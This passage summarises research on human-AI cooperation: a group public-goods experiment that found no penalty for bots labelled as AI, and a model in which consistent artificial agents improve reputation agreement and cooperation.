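Many early agents will deal with people as well as other agents. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested whether people cooperate less when they believe one member of their group is an AI. They put 236 people into groups of three and added a bot to each group. In each of ten rounds, each member chose how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Some groups learned the fourth member was an AI, while others believed it was human. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

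The label made no significant difference, and the results rule out an average effect of more than about 4 tokens. People began by contributing 40 to 50 tokens and ended at 30 to 40, whether or not they thought the bot was human. More surprisingly, the bot's strategy also made little difference. A likely reason is that members saw only the group's total contribution. They couldn't tell who had been generous, so they couldn't reward anyone for it or follow a forgiving agent's example.

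Mutzner and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments on pairs, in which people consistently cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one. Researchers call this difference the "machine penalty". Most commercial dealings are more like these pairs than like anonymous groups. An agent that copied its partner's last move could turn a person's initial reluctance to cooperate into lasting mutual defection, so it seems sensible for agents to be somewhat more forgiving towards people, at least in the first few rounds.

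Consistent agents could also help people agree about whom to trust. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which simulated people hold private, sometimes conflicting opinions of each other. The model adds copies of an artificial agent that follow a fixed strategy and share one opinion of each person. Even when only a small share of their interactions were with these agents, the simulated people agreed more about each other's reputations, recognised more refusals as justified and cooperated more under most of the norms tested.

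Pires and Santos also assumed, based on earlier psychological research, that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their actions. This puts a strict AI agent at a disadvantage, because observers may accept a person's reason for refusing to help a known defector but see only that the agent didn't help.
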